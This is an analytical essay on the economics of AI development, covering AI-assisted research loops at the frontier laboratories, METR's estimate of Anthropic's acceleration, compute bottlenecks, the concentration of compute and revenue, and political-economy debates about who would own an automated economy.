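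Global Crossing, which owned one of the largest cable networks in the world, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. A new investor later bought 61.5 per cent of it for $250 million. WorldCom followed in July, after an accounting fraud, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Investors could lose nearly everything even though they were right about how important the internet would become. The internet kept growing, and the cables still worked. Their new owners had paid very little for them, and the cheap capacity helped companies that started in the following decade.

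Most of the fibre lay unused, whereas Anthropic has too few computers to serve its existing customers, a difference that favours investors in the AI boom. The largest builders are also profitable companies with other businesses, although three of the four can no longer pay for construction with the cash those businesses bring in.

AI chips become outdated much faster than fibre-optic cables, which should worry investors. A cable from 2000 could carry far more traffic ten years later once its owner had fitted better equipment at each end. An AI chip can't be upgraded in this way, and a newer one may do the same work for a fraction of the electricity. If funding ran out, the buildings and grid connections would keep much of their value, but whoever bought the chips cheaply would have only a few years to find a use for them.

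## When AI speeds up AI research

The loop through data centres, customers and investors takes more than a year to complete. A shorter loop runs inside the laboratory, where researchers use today's model to help build the next one. If the new model makes them faster, the one after it arrives sooner. This loop can repeat without anyone having to sell anything first.

Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, though they disagree about what the term covers. Some use it whenever AI helps with its own development, which is already common. Others reserve it for AI that designs and trains its successor without human help, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have built.

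### The steps of the loop

Suppose a researcher thinks a change in training would make a model better at long calculations. She works out the details, somebody writes the code, and the lab trains two small models, one with the change and one without. If the change helps, she tries it on larger models. If it still helps, her colleagues use it to train the lab's next main model, which assists her with her next idea.

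Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs, already do much of the coding. They can also watch experiments and look for faults. People still choose what to work on and judge the results. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the company's agents produce.

Compute is another limit, because each experiment occupies chips that another experiment could have used. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. Experiments also take time. If the code takes a day to write and the small models take a week to train, an agent that writes the code in a minute shortens the project from eight days to seven.

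Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, thinks the loop could still become extremely fast. He told Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be behind today's biggest innovations. A laboratory with AI systems as good as these researchers could run thousands or millions of copies. Davidson suggests that capabilities might then improve a thousandfold in a year. A study based on interviews with AI researchers put the possible speed-up lower, at between 2 and 20 times. All the copies would have to share the laboratory's chips, both to operate and to run experiments.

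### What the laboratories measure

Claude writes about 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges into its shared software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic also says that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But the number of lines doesn't measure how good the code is or whether an experiment worked.

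When AI speeds up only part of a project, the remaining work limits how much faster the whole project can go. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI does 80 hours of that work ten times faster. The project now takes 28 hours, 8 for the sped-up work and 20 for the rest, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, which is only five times faster. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

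Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers more of the research process. It has six levels, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the measured work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of it had reached AL5.

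In September OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation, though this figure doesn't measure how much they achieved.

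Agents' success rate also rose between January and July. But a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, which might be due to the agents or to the extra compute OpenAI had acquired. The company warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures.

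A test by METR gives some idea of how well AI does without such help. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. After 82 improvements, training was 33 times faster. METR estimated that people had spent about 16 hours on each 1 per cent improvement, mostly on ideas that failed. It then let six AI models work on a highly optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000, enough to pay people for about four 1 per cent improvements. By then, AI agents had made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

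### A condition for acceleration inside the laboratory

AI research raises algorithmic efficiency, higher efficiency makes models more capable, and more capable models add to research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this loop must be to sustain itself. Algorithmic efficiency is their measure of progress in AI methods, and it triples when a new method trains an equally good model with a third of the compute.

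The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. The loop gain is the product of three of them:

*g* = *r* × *e* × *c*

Here *r* measures how much extra research raises algorithmic efficiency, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The effect of better models on research effort is *e*, and the effect of better algorithms on the models is *c*. If *g* is above 1, progress accelerates even if the laboratory adds no staff or chips. This condition resembles the one for the whole economy, but applies on a much smaller scale.

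They estimate *r* at 1 because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research staff and chips have also roughly tripled. They get *c* from how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with training compute. Doubling compute adds about 4.5 points, which makes *c* 6.5 on the scale they use. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

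For example, suppose a laboratory doubles its research effort. Its algorithms eventually become twice as efficient, and its models gain 4.5 points. If each point raises research effort by about 15 per cent, those gains double it again, and each round is as strong as the last. At 9 per cent a point, research effort rises by only 47 per cent, and the rounds get weaker.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, in recent years, each additional point in a model's score has raised productivity by 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's staff have since said that AI makes them four times as productive, which matches a 9 per cent gain per point compounded over 16 points. This rate implies a loop gain of a little under 0.6. Cunningham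 and colleagues conclude that the loop does not sustain itself yet but appears to be getting stronger.

They think the staff's figure is probably too high. It also covers only people's work, and research needs compute too. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models. If human work has the same weight in research, making it four times as productive raises total research effort by about 60 per cent, or only 3 per cent a point.

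Other estimates lead to the opposite conclusion. One, which is listed but not used in the calculation, is that algorithms have become ten times as efficient each year, counting improvements at every stage of development. This would make *r* about 2.1 and lower the threshold to roughly 7 per cent, so the loop would already sustain itself at 9 per cent. But research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for determining whether the industry has crossed the threshold.

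Even a loop above the threshold might stay there only briefly. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in training, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Training still needs 50.5 per cent of the original compute, so overall efficiency does not quite double. AI can then do little more until it learns to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a growth spurt.

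### METR's study of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic said that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. This mattered because the company had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI let it make two years of progress in one. Anthropic invited METR to check the figure, and METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed its staff.

METR published its conclusions on 5 November. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Drawing on other evidence as well, METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause,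 and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

The philosopher Toby Ord questioned the trend in the scores because Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he found a speed-up of only about 1.4. The AI-safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR relied mainly on other evidence, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. But Anthropic removed most of that evidence from the public report, so outsiders cannot tell how well it addresses Ord's objection. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a statement carried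 by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

The index also covers only tasks that are easy to grade. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with its rivals' models than with its own past, and METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up. The newsletter writer thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that three of the models in the analysis are unreleased, and that the estimate was about 1.7 without recent internal models.

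Staff reported much larger effects. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. That was twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort had really doubled, the loop would pass the 15 per cent threshold as long as the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher.

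METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains speed up the company as a whole by less. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

Anthropic soon revised its August statement. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, and Anthropic said in a later version of its IPO filing that it had crossed its threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expected from its next models.

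A doubling of the pace of progress does not show that the loop sustains itself, because a loop with a gain below 1 can also produce it. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, if a laboratory's staff and chips keep growing at their usual rate, adding a loop with a gain of 0.5 eventually doubles the pace, and a gain of 0.67 triples it, after which the pace stays the same. With a gain above 1, the pace would double and then keep rising.

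Telling these cases apart would therefore require measuring the pace several times. METR's estimate is independent, but it comes from a single study. METR says the speed-up may be increasing, which would be better evidence for a self-sustaining loop than the doubling is.

### Whether AI can replace compute in research

If a laboratory had ten times as many good researchers but no more chips, it might find better ways to use its chips, or the new researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which is near zero if the two have to grow together.

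*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first empirical estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at frontier laboratories, based on how the laboratories combined the two as relative prices changed. Its main model suggested that laboratories can easily substitute one for the other. When the model was adjusted because frontier researchers have to test ideas on ever larger AI models, the estimate fell to about zero, which would mean almost no substitution is possible.

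This change matters so much because a laboratory can buy ten times as many chips and still run no more experiments, if each experiment also needs ten times as many. In the main model, that laboratory has far more compute for each researcher, while in the alternative its researchers have no more experiments to learn from. Whitfill and Wu had too little data to decide between the models, and they proposed experiments that would measure the elasticity directly.

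Some improvements show benefits only at scale, so researchers can't always save compute by testing them on small models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either training compute or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. If efficiency is 20 and compute is 10, capability is 10 × 10, or 100. Doubling efficiency to 40 adds nothing, while doubling compute to 20 raises capability to 400. A laboratory in this position would need more compute before better algorithms from its AI researchers could raise capability.

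*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) divides research into tasks that all depend on one another and examines when AI can take over the human share. It distinguishes AI that does more work with the same chips from AI that can do tasks only people could do before. Ten times as many agents writing code will not help much if only people can decide which results to trust, whereas even a slow agent that can make that decision removes the obstacle. The model covers only the replacement of human thinking by AI and leaves the full role of compute to later work, so it cannot settle whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop.

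METR saw no sign at Anthropic that a lack of chips, data or new ideas would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. METR also found that compute growth did not cause the acceleration, but Anthropic's spending on compute was growing quickly during the study, so it is unclear whether progress would keep accelerating if that growth stopped. The evidence so far shows that AI can greatly speed up work at a laboratory with plenty of new chips, but it does not show that AI can substitute for those chips.

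### What the shorter loop needs from the market

The use of AI in AI research is the best support so far for the claim that techno-capital acceleration sustains itself, because a laboratory can use a better model in its own research within days. It also concentrates the acceleration in a few firms, since only a company with a frontier model and enough chips can carry out the whole cycle of using one model to build a better one. The first company to do so might widen its lead.

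Such a company still needs a lot of money. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower, but chips used for research can't serve customers at the same time. When AI takes over research, some of the money that went to wages goes to compute instead.

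The two loops can also strengthen each other. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the effect of the loop through revenue and compute adds to that of the loop inside the laboratory. If the inner loop has a gain of about 0.56, the outer one needs to supply another 0.44 to bring the total to 1. As a rough calculation, training compute alone could supply this if each point on the Epoch index raised a laboratory's budget by about 7 per cent and compute grew in proportion. With the index rising 14 points a year, better models would have to increase the budget about 2.6-fold every year.

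Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, so a loop in which revenue funds better models, which then bring in more revenue, could conceivably sustain itself. But part of that growth comes from customers who are only now finding uses for older models, and laboratories still get most of their budgets from investors. A combined loop between technology and capital could sustain itself even if neither the research loop nor the revenue loop could alone, but nobody has measured it.

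The revenue half depends on whether AI improves at work that customers will pay for. Research on algorithms has quick, clear tests, such as whether a model trains faster, but the abilities that a hospital or law firm needs are much harder to test. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. A laboratory might improve narrow capabilities very quickly and still have little new to sell, although a narrow system could discover a method that makes AI better at everything.

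*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, an essay from May 2026, argues that becoming good at solving problems requires a supply of problems, which only slow and expensive work in the real world provides. For instance, an AI system might have to handle thousands of building projects before it could manage one well, and faster chips would not speed up physical steps such as drying concrete. If this is right, a laboratory could not develop general superintelligence inside its own data centre, and would need customers to supply problems as well as revenue.

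## Why the loop concentrates AI development, and what works against it

A laboratory with a good model, many chips and paying customers can use all three to build a better model. If these advantages keep growing, the loop between technology and capital should leave fewer companies at the frontier each year. Whether this is happening depends on how one measures concentration, because the company with the best model may not own the chips it runs on or earn the most money, and the people who own a laboratory may not make its decisions.

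### Four kinds of concentration

The capability lead, meaning which company has the best model, changes often. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 had the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. This count appears to be of models, so it would include times when a company overtook its own model.

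Different tests also produce different leaders. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had the best score on Epoch's index, but Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second. It ranked Meta third among the laboratories.

Ownership of compute is much more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* estimates that Google alone owns about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, mostly in chips it designed. These estimates miss some owners.

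The laboratories that use the compute are more evenly matched. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures their use in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide enough that DeepMind may have used more than OpenAI. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, mostly from the large cloud companies.

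Revenue is harder to compare, because Google and Meta earn money from AI inside much larger businesses. Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI, however. At the beginning of 2025, Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $1 billion and OpenAI's was $5.5 billion, according to *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025). By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's was $81 billion and OpenAI's was about $50 billion.

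The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) puts Anthropic's share of business use at 32 per cent, OpenAI's at 25 per cent, down from 50 per cent in 2023, and Google's at 20 per cent. The Tech Portal gives no source for these figures, but if they are right, the leader lost half its share in two years while three companies still held more than three quarters of the market.

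No one publishes an index of decision-making power, but Anthropic's prospectus shows how far it can differ from ownership. Amazon holds close to 11 per cent of the company and Alphabet nearly 10 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates*, but these shares carry no votes. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that the seven founders together hold about 10 per cent. They also control a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Any four of them can decide how to vote that share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

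The founders' control is limited because a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the directors. However, thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outsiders also have power over the company. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a contract under which Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX, a competitor, for $1.25 billion a month. Either company can cancel it with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take away part of Anthropic's compute.

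| What is concentrated | Latest measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Capability lead | Median model on top for about seven weeks | Much less lasting than in 2023 |
| Ownership of compute | Five companies own 71% | Up from 63% in early 2024 |
| Revenue | Run rates of $81bn (Anthropic) and about $50bn (OpenAI) | Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI |
| Power to decide | At Anthropic, four people can direct 50.1% of most shareholder votes | No measure across companies |

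### Why size helps

Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning one company can serve it more cheaply than several. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier. Three years later, several companies are at the frontier, but most of the forces that worried Vipra and Korinek remain.

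The most important cause of concentration is the fixed cost of training, which stays the same however many people use the model. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train, is used for one year, and costs $50 per customer to run in that time. A company with 100 million customers breaks even by charging each of them $150, while a company with 20 million has to charge $550.

Anthropic's accounts fit this pattern. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its revenue grew 14-fold and its compute bill less than fourfold. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that the bill fell from 201 to 55 per cent of revenue. More efficient models probably also contributed to the fall. The ratio rose to about 58 per cent in the third quarter, when Anthropic was buying expensive short-term compute, so growth does not always lower compute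 costs relative to revenue.

A growing market makes room for more laboratories only if the cost of staying at the frontier grows more slowly than the market. Suppose customers pay laboratories $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each laboratory has to spend $10 billion a year on training to stay at the frontier. Six equal laboratories can cover their costs. If the market triples and training costs stay the same, 18 can. But if the six use the new money to triple their training budgets, staying at the frontier costs $30 billion a year and there is still room for only six.

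The economist John Sutton studied industries in which companies compete by raising their own fixed costs and growth produces larger companies rather than more companies. Frontier AI looks similar. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research compute and AI companies' revenue have both grown about threefold a year.

Large companies can also raise money more cheaply. A $30 billion data centre costs $1.5 billion a year in interest at 5 per cent and $2.7 billion at 9 per cent. Thezvi notes that Anthropic's bonds are rated just below investment grade, but the company has partners with better credit. According to Cape Fear Advisors, one company has borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, and the chip supplier Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of this debt. A start-up with an equally good idea would struggle to find such a guarantor.

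Capital markets favour companies that investors already trust, but investors also made it possible for a newcomer to catch up. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, started the company in 2021 and soon raised hundreds of millions of dollars. By June 2026 they had raised $141 billion, most of which they had not yet spent.

Money is less useful when chips are scarce. Established laboratories have reserved capacity years ahead, so a newcomer that raises $5 billion may have to wait for new capacity. Cloud companies also decide how much compute to keep for their own models and how much to rent to competitors. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) adds that these companies can see some of Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could influence how they allocate compute. Google therefore has information about Anthropic that rivals without a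 cloud business lack.

A laboratory's existing customers help pay for its next model. By September 2026, the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much in total, even counting those who had cut their spending or left. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

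Customers may also supply useful data. If a programmer runs a model's code and it fails, the laboratory can learn from the failure, provided the customer allows it. Search engines improved their results by recording which links people clicked, but conversations give a much weaker indication of whether the user is satisfied than clicks do, according to *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2024). OpenAI has around a billion users and still lost half its share of business use between 2023 and 2025, which suggests that the advantage from customer data is limited.

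A laboratory can also use its best model in its own research before anybody else can buy or imitate it. If it keeps each model to itself for three months, and rivals need four months after the release to match it, its researchers have better tools than their rivals for seven months, though public rankings show only a four-month lead. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan for recursive self-improvement, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Using models to speed up research could become the strongest mechanism concentrating AI development. So far there is little sign of a runaway lead, since METR thought Anthropic's recent acceleration might partly reflect catching up.

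### What works against concentration

On common tests, the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best private ones. That is less than 5 points on the Epoch index at the recent pace of 14 points a year. A hospital can run an open-weight model on rented computers, without sending patients' records to an AI laboratory. The gap may be wider in real work, because developers can prepare their models for well-known tests. It would also matter more if progress accelerated, because at twice the present pace a four-month lag would be more than 9 points.

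The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that a million tokens (short pieces of text) from a model about as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. Companies still have to compete on price. The Paypers reports that OpenAI cut the prices of its cheaper models in 2026 and told investors it might cut them further. A monopolist with the same costs would have had less reason to pass the savings on to customers.

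Training a model of a given quality also becomes cheaper. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that cost $900 million to train costs $300 million a year later and $100 million after two years, even without cheaper chips. More companies can then afford to build what only the leaders could build before. But if the leaders triple their budgets every year, their newest model costs $8.1 billion after two years, 81 times as much as a copy of the old one. This progress therefore lets many companies compete behind the frontier but doesn't make it cheaper to join the leaders. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek expected the market to divide in roughly this way.

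Chinese laboratories have also made AI less dependent on a few American companies. Lu (2026), in *AI技术加速，可能成为资本主义完美的爆破点*, estimates that the United States has about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and China about 25 per cent. He adds that by February 2026 developers had called Chinese models more than any others for several weeks, and that China accounted for over half of the world market in exported tokens. Lu, a professor at China's National Innovation Institute, gives no source for these numbers. His figure for the United States is hard to reconcile with Epoch's 71 per cent for five American companies, unless he counts chips by location rather than owner. If he is roughly right about usage, Chinese companies have attracted many users despite having much less compute, though they probably earned much less from each user because open-weight models are cheap.

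Ideas also spread when people change jobs. Anthropic itself exists because a group of OpenAI's researchers left and took their experience with them.

### How a crowded frontier and concentrated compute fit together

On a hypothetical street, five restaurants rent their buildings from two landlords. The restaurants compete fiercely, and the most popular one changes every few weeks. Each tries to win customers by adding tables, so each needs more space. Their competition keeps meals cheap and raises the rent.

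Frontier laboratories are in a similar position. When customers bought Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud in 2025, those companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar, according to Reuters. Such sales made up 47 per cent of Anthropic's revenue that year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute. If both figures applied to the same sale, about 71 cents would go to the companies that resold the model or supplied the compute, leaving Anthropic about 29 cents for everything else.

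Amazon and Google also own about a fifth of Anthropic between them. If Anthropic takes a customer from Google's Gemini, Google loses a sale but may gain a cloud order and a slightly more valuable investment. The companies that own the compute can therefore do well whichever laboratory is ahead, as long as the laboratories keep buying it.

Rapid imitation can even make it harder for a newcomer to reach the frontier. If a laboratory spends $10 billion on a model and can charge extra for it only during the four months before others catch up, it has to earn $2.5 billion a month above its running costs to recover the money. A company with thousands of large customers may manage that, but one that still has to find customers will not. Open-weight models protect customers from high prices, but they also leave less profit for an additional frontier laboratory.

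Companies can switch between developing AI models and renting out data centre capacity, or do both, as Google always has. SpaceX built data centres for its own models and now rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google, as Epoch AI notes.

### What Marx, Land and the techno-optimists expected

In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Marx distinguished two ways a capitalist's holdings can grow. In concentration, an owner reinvests profits. A mill owner who spends a year's earnings on more looms increases his capital without anyone else's having to shrink. In centralisation, existing capital comes under fewer owners, as when the mill owner buys a bankrupt neighbour's mill. Marx expected large capitals to defeat small ones because they produce more cheaply.

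Marx thought that credit speeds this up by pooling many people's savings. His example was the railways, which no single owner could have paid for but joint-stock companies built quickly. A modern example is Anthropic's share sale, which raised $81.3 billion. Marx added, in notes that Engels published as the third volume of *Capital*, that such companies give a few people control over other people's money. Anthropic's founders, for example, hold a tenth of the company and direct half the votes.

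The compute figures support Marx, with the qualification that the five largest owners raised their share mainly by buying more chips, not by taking over one another. Marx called this kind of growth concentration, and others could not match the owners' pace. He also noticed that capitals split and new ones form, which happened when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. He never said how quickly centralisation would overcome this, so a changing lead among five laboratories does not refute him. A long decline in the five owners' share of compute while the industry kept growing would be a problem for his theory.

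Land says that capital needs division to escape control, but he does not predict that it will stay divided. The laboratories hold the lead only briefly, which suggests that they are still "at war", as he puts it. Their shared investors and landlords fit his picture less well, since Amazon can influence several competitors at once.

Andreessen trusts markets to prevent monopolies, and his best evidence comes from revenue. OpenAI had the best-known product in the industry and more than five times Anthropic's revenue run rate, but Anthropic overtook it in under two years without help from a competition authority. However, Anthropic relied on two of the largest companies in the world for money, chips and customers. His theory would look stronger if a laboratory had reached the frontier without such a partner.

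The founders of effective accelerationism want many different groups to develop AI. Open-weight models lag the frontier by four months, which gives the founders much of what they want for the *use* of AI. Development is further from what they want, because five companies own most of the compute needed to train the next frontier model.

| Evidence | Expectation it supports | Expectation it weakens |
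|---|---|---|
| Median model leads for about seven weeks | Land's rival capitals and Andreessen's competition | An early, lasting winner |
| Five owners' share of compute rose to 71% | Marx's growth of large capitals | e/acc's dispersed development |
| Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue | Andreessen's trust in challengers | A permanent advantage for the first company |
| Open-weight models are about four months behind | e/acc's wide access to AI | Control of AI use by a few laboratories |
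| Four people can direct half of Anthropic's votes | Marx on control of other people's capital | e/acc's dispersed decisions |

### A free market or an alliance with the state

All of these theories treat companies and governments as separate, which some critics think is the mistake. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that AI mainly strengthens companies that were already dominant. These companies had the data, computers and money that large models require, and Amazon and Microsoft backed the apparent challengers. The institute expected data centre owners to benefit from the construction boom even if AI disappointed, partly because governments were helping to pay for the construction.

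The compute figures support much of this account. The institute was wrong about demand, since it saw no profitable use for AI, either then or in the near future. Anthropic earned an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but made a loss again in the third.

CounterPunch, a left-wing magazine, goes further and calls the industry a "collusive state-capitalist oligopoly". Citing the Brookings Institution, it reports that the American government's commitments to AI contracts had grown more than tenfold since 2024, to $7.2 billion, nearly all of it from the Pentagon. Contracts already signed could eventually be worth $91.8 billion. But $7.2 billion is only about 1 per cent of what the four biggest companies plan to invest in 2026. CounterPunch also counts grants, infrastructure and support for chip factories, which it puts in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This help shows that the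 industry does not depend on markets alone, but it is not evidence of collusion, which would require the companies to agree not to compete.

Toscano (2026), in *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, asks whether a new form of capitalist power is developing around the large technology companies. His main example is Palantir, which supplies data-analysis software to armies, police and immigration authorities. He does not blame one administration, because he observes that both liberal and conservative governments built up the tools that Palantir's software supports. Palantir is a good example of close ties between a company and a state, but it does not train frontier models, and OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from customers other than governments.

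Marxist writers also disagree about the technology. *Marxism in the Age of AI* (Villarreal, 2026) criticises the left for dismissing artificial general intelligence as marketing. Villarreal expects machines as broadly capable as humans to arrive by 2040 and bring a new phase of class struggle. If he is right, a collapse in share prices would not end the concentration of power, because the machines would still be worth owning.

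Lu compares AI with railways and electricity, which took decades to spread and so gave societies time to change their laws and institutions. By contrast, a few companies on the American west coast gained control of models, compute and data within several years. He argues that right-wing accelerationists have since joined forces with the American state, and that their attempt to rescue capitalism may hasten its collapse, as left accelerationists once hoped to do.

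He contrasts this with China, where he says national strategy directs AI and the government has more ways to limit the damage. A government that directs companies can prevent them from becoming too powerful, but it does so by concentrating power in its own hands. Mitra and colleagues warn that even if a private company behaves responsibly, an autocratic government may later take over the power the company has built up.

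Defenders of the market can reply that the laboratories take each other's customers, which allies do not usually do. In September 2025 Weber and Renbarger described a "wide-open competition" among Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. A year earlier they would have named mainly Google and OpenAI, with its partner Microsoft. Since September 2025 prices have continued to fall, and large customers have moved between laboratories within months.

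This reply is convincing about models but much less so about the industry as a whole. A customer choosing between Claude and Gemini benefits from competition, but a founder who needs a large cluster of chips has to negotiate with one of a few companies that may also be her rivals.

### Who would own an automated economy

Even with fierce competition, most people might end up with little if machines did nearly all the work. Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue this in their 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They begin with the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to become more unequal unless wars, taxes or other shocks interrupt the process. They think he was probably wrong about the past but would be right about a fully automated future.

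How investment affects wages and profits depends on whether machines need workers. When a bakery buys a second oven, it needs another baker, so more capital increases the demand for labour and wages rise. If bakers are scarce, each further oven also adds less profit. If an oven could bake and sell bread and repair itself without workers, its owner could keep adding ovens without hiring anyone, and a shortage of bakers would no longer reduce the profit from each one. People who have only their labour to sell would gain nothing from the investment.

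Suppose Ana has $100,000 in savings and Ben has $10 million, and both earn 5 per cent a year. While Ana has a good salary, she can add to her savings. If automation eliminates her salary, she has only the $5,000 a year that her savings earn, and she spends all of it. Ben earns $500,000, spends $100,000 and reinvests the rest, so his wealth grows by 4 per cent a year. At that rate he has about $71 million after 50 years while Ana still has $100,000, so his wealth has risen from 100 times hers to about 711 times.

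Trammell and Patel conclude that, if nothing else disrupts large fortunes, a steeply progressive tax on capital would be almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Governments would have to apply it worldwide, because owners could otherwise move their capital to the country with the lowest rate.

There are good reasons to doubt parts of this. Fortunes often shrink when heirs divide them, give them away or invest badly. Someone who put all her money into the leading AI company of 2023 would not have owned the leader of 2026. But Ben can avoid this problem by buying shares in every large company, and AI advisers might make his heirs better investors.

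The return on capital may also fall. If anyone can order another self-repairing oven, bread becomes cheap and ovens earn little. The profits would go to the owners of whatever remained scarce, such as land, energy or a model that nobody could copy. Concentrated AI development could therefore keep returns high if it led to a lasting monopoly, whereas open-weight models would help bring them down.

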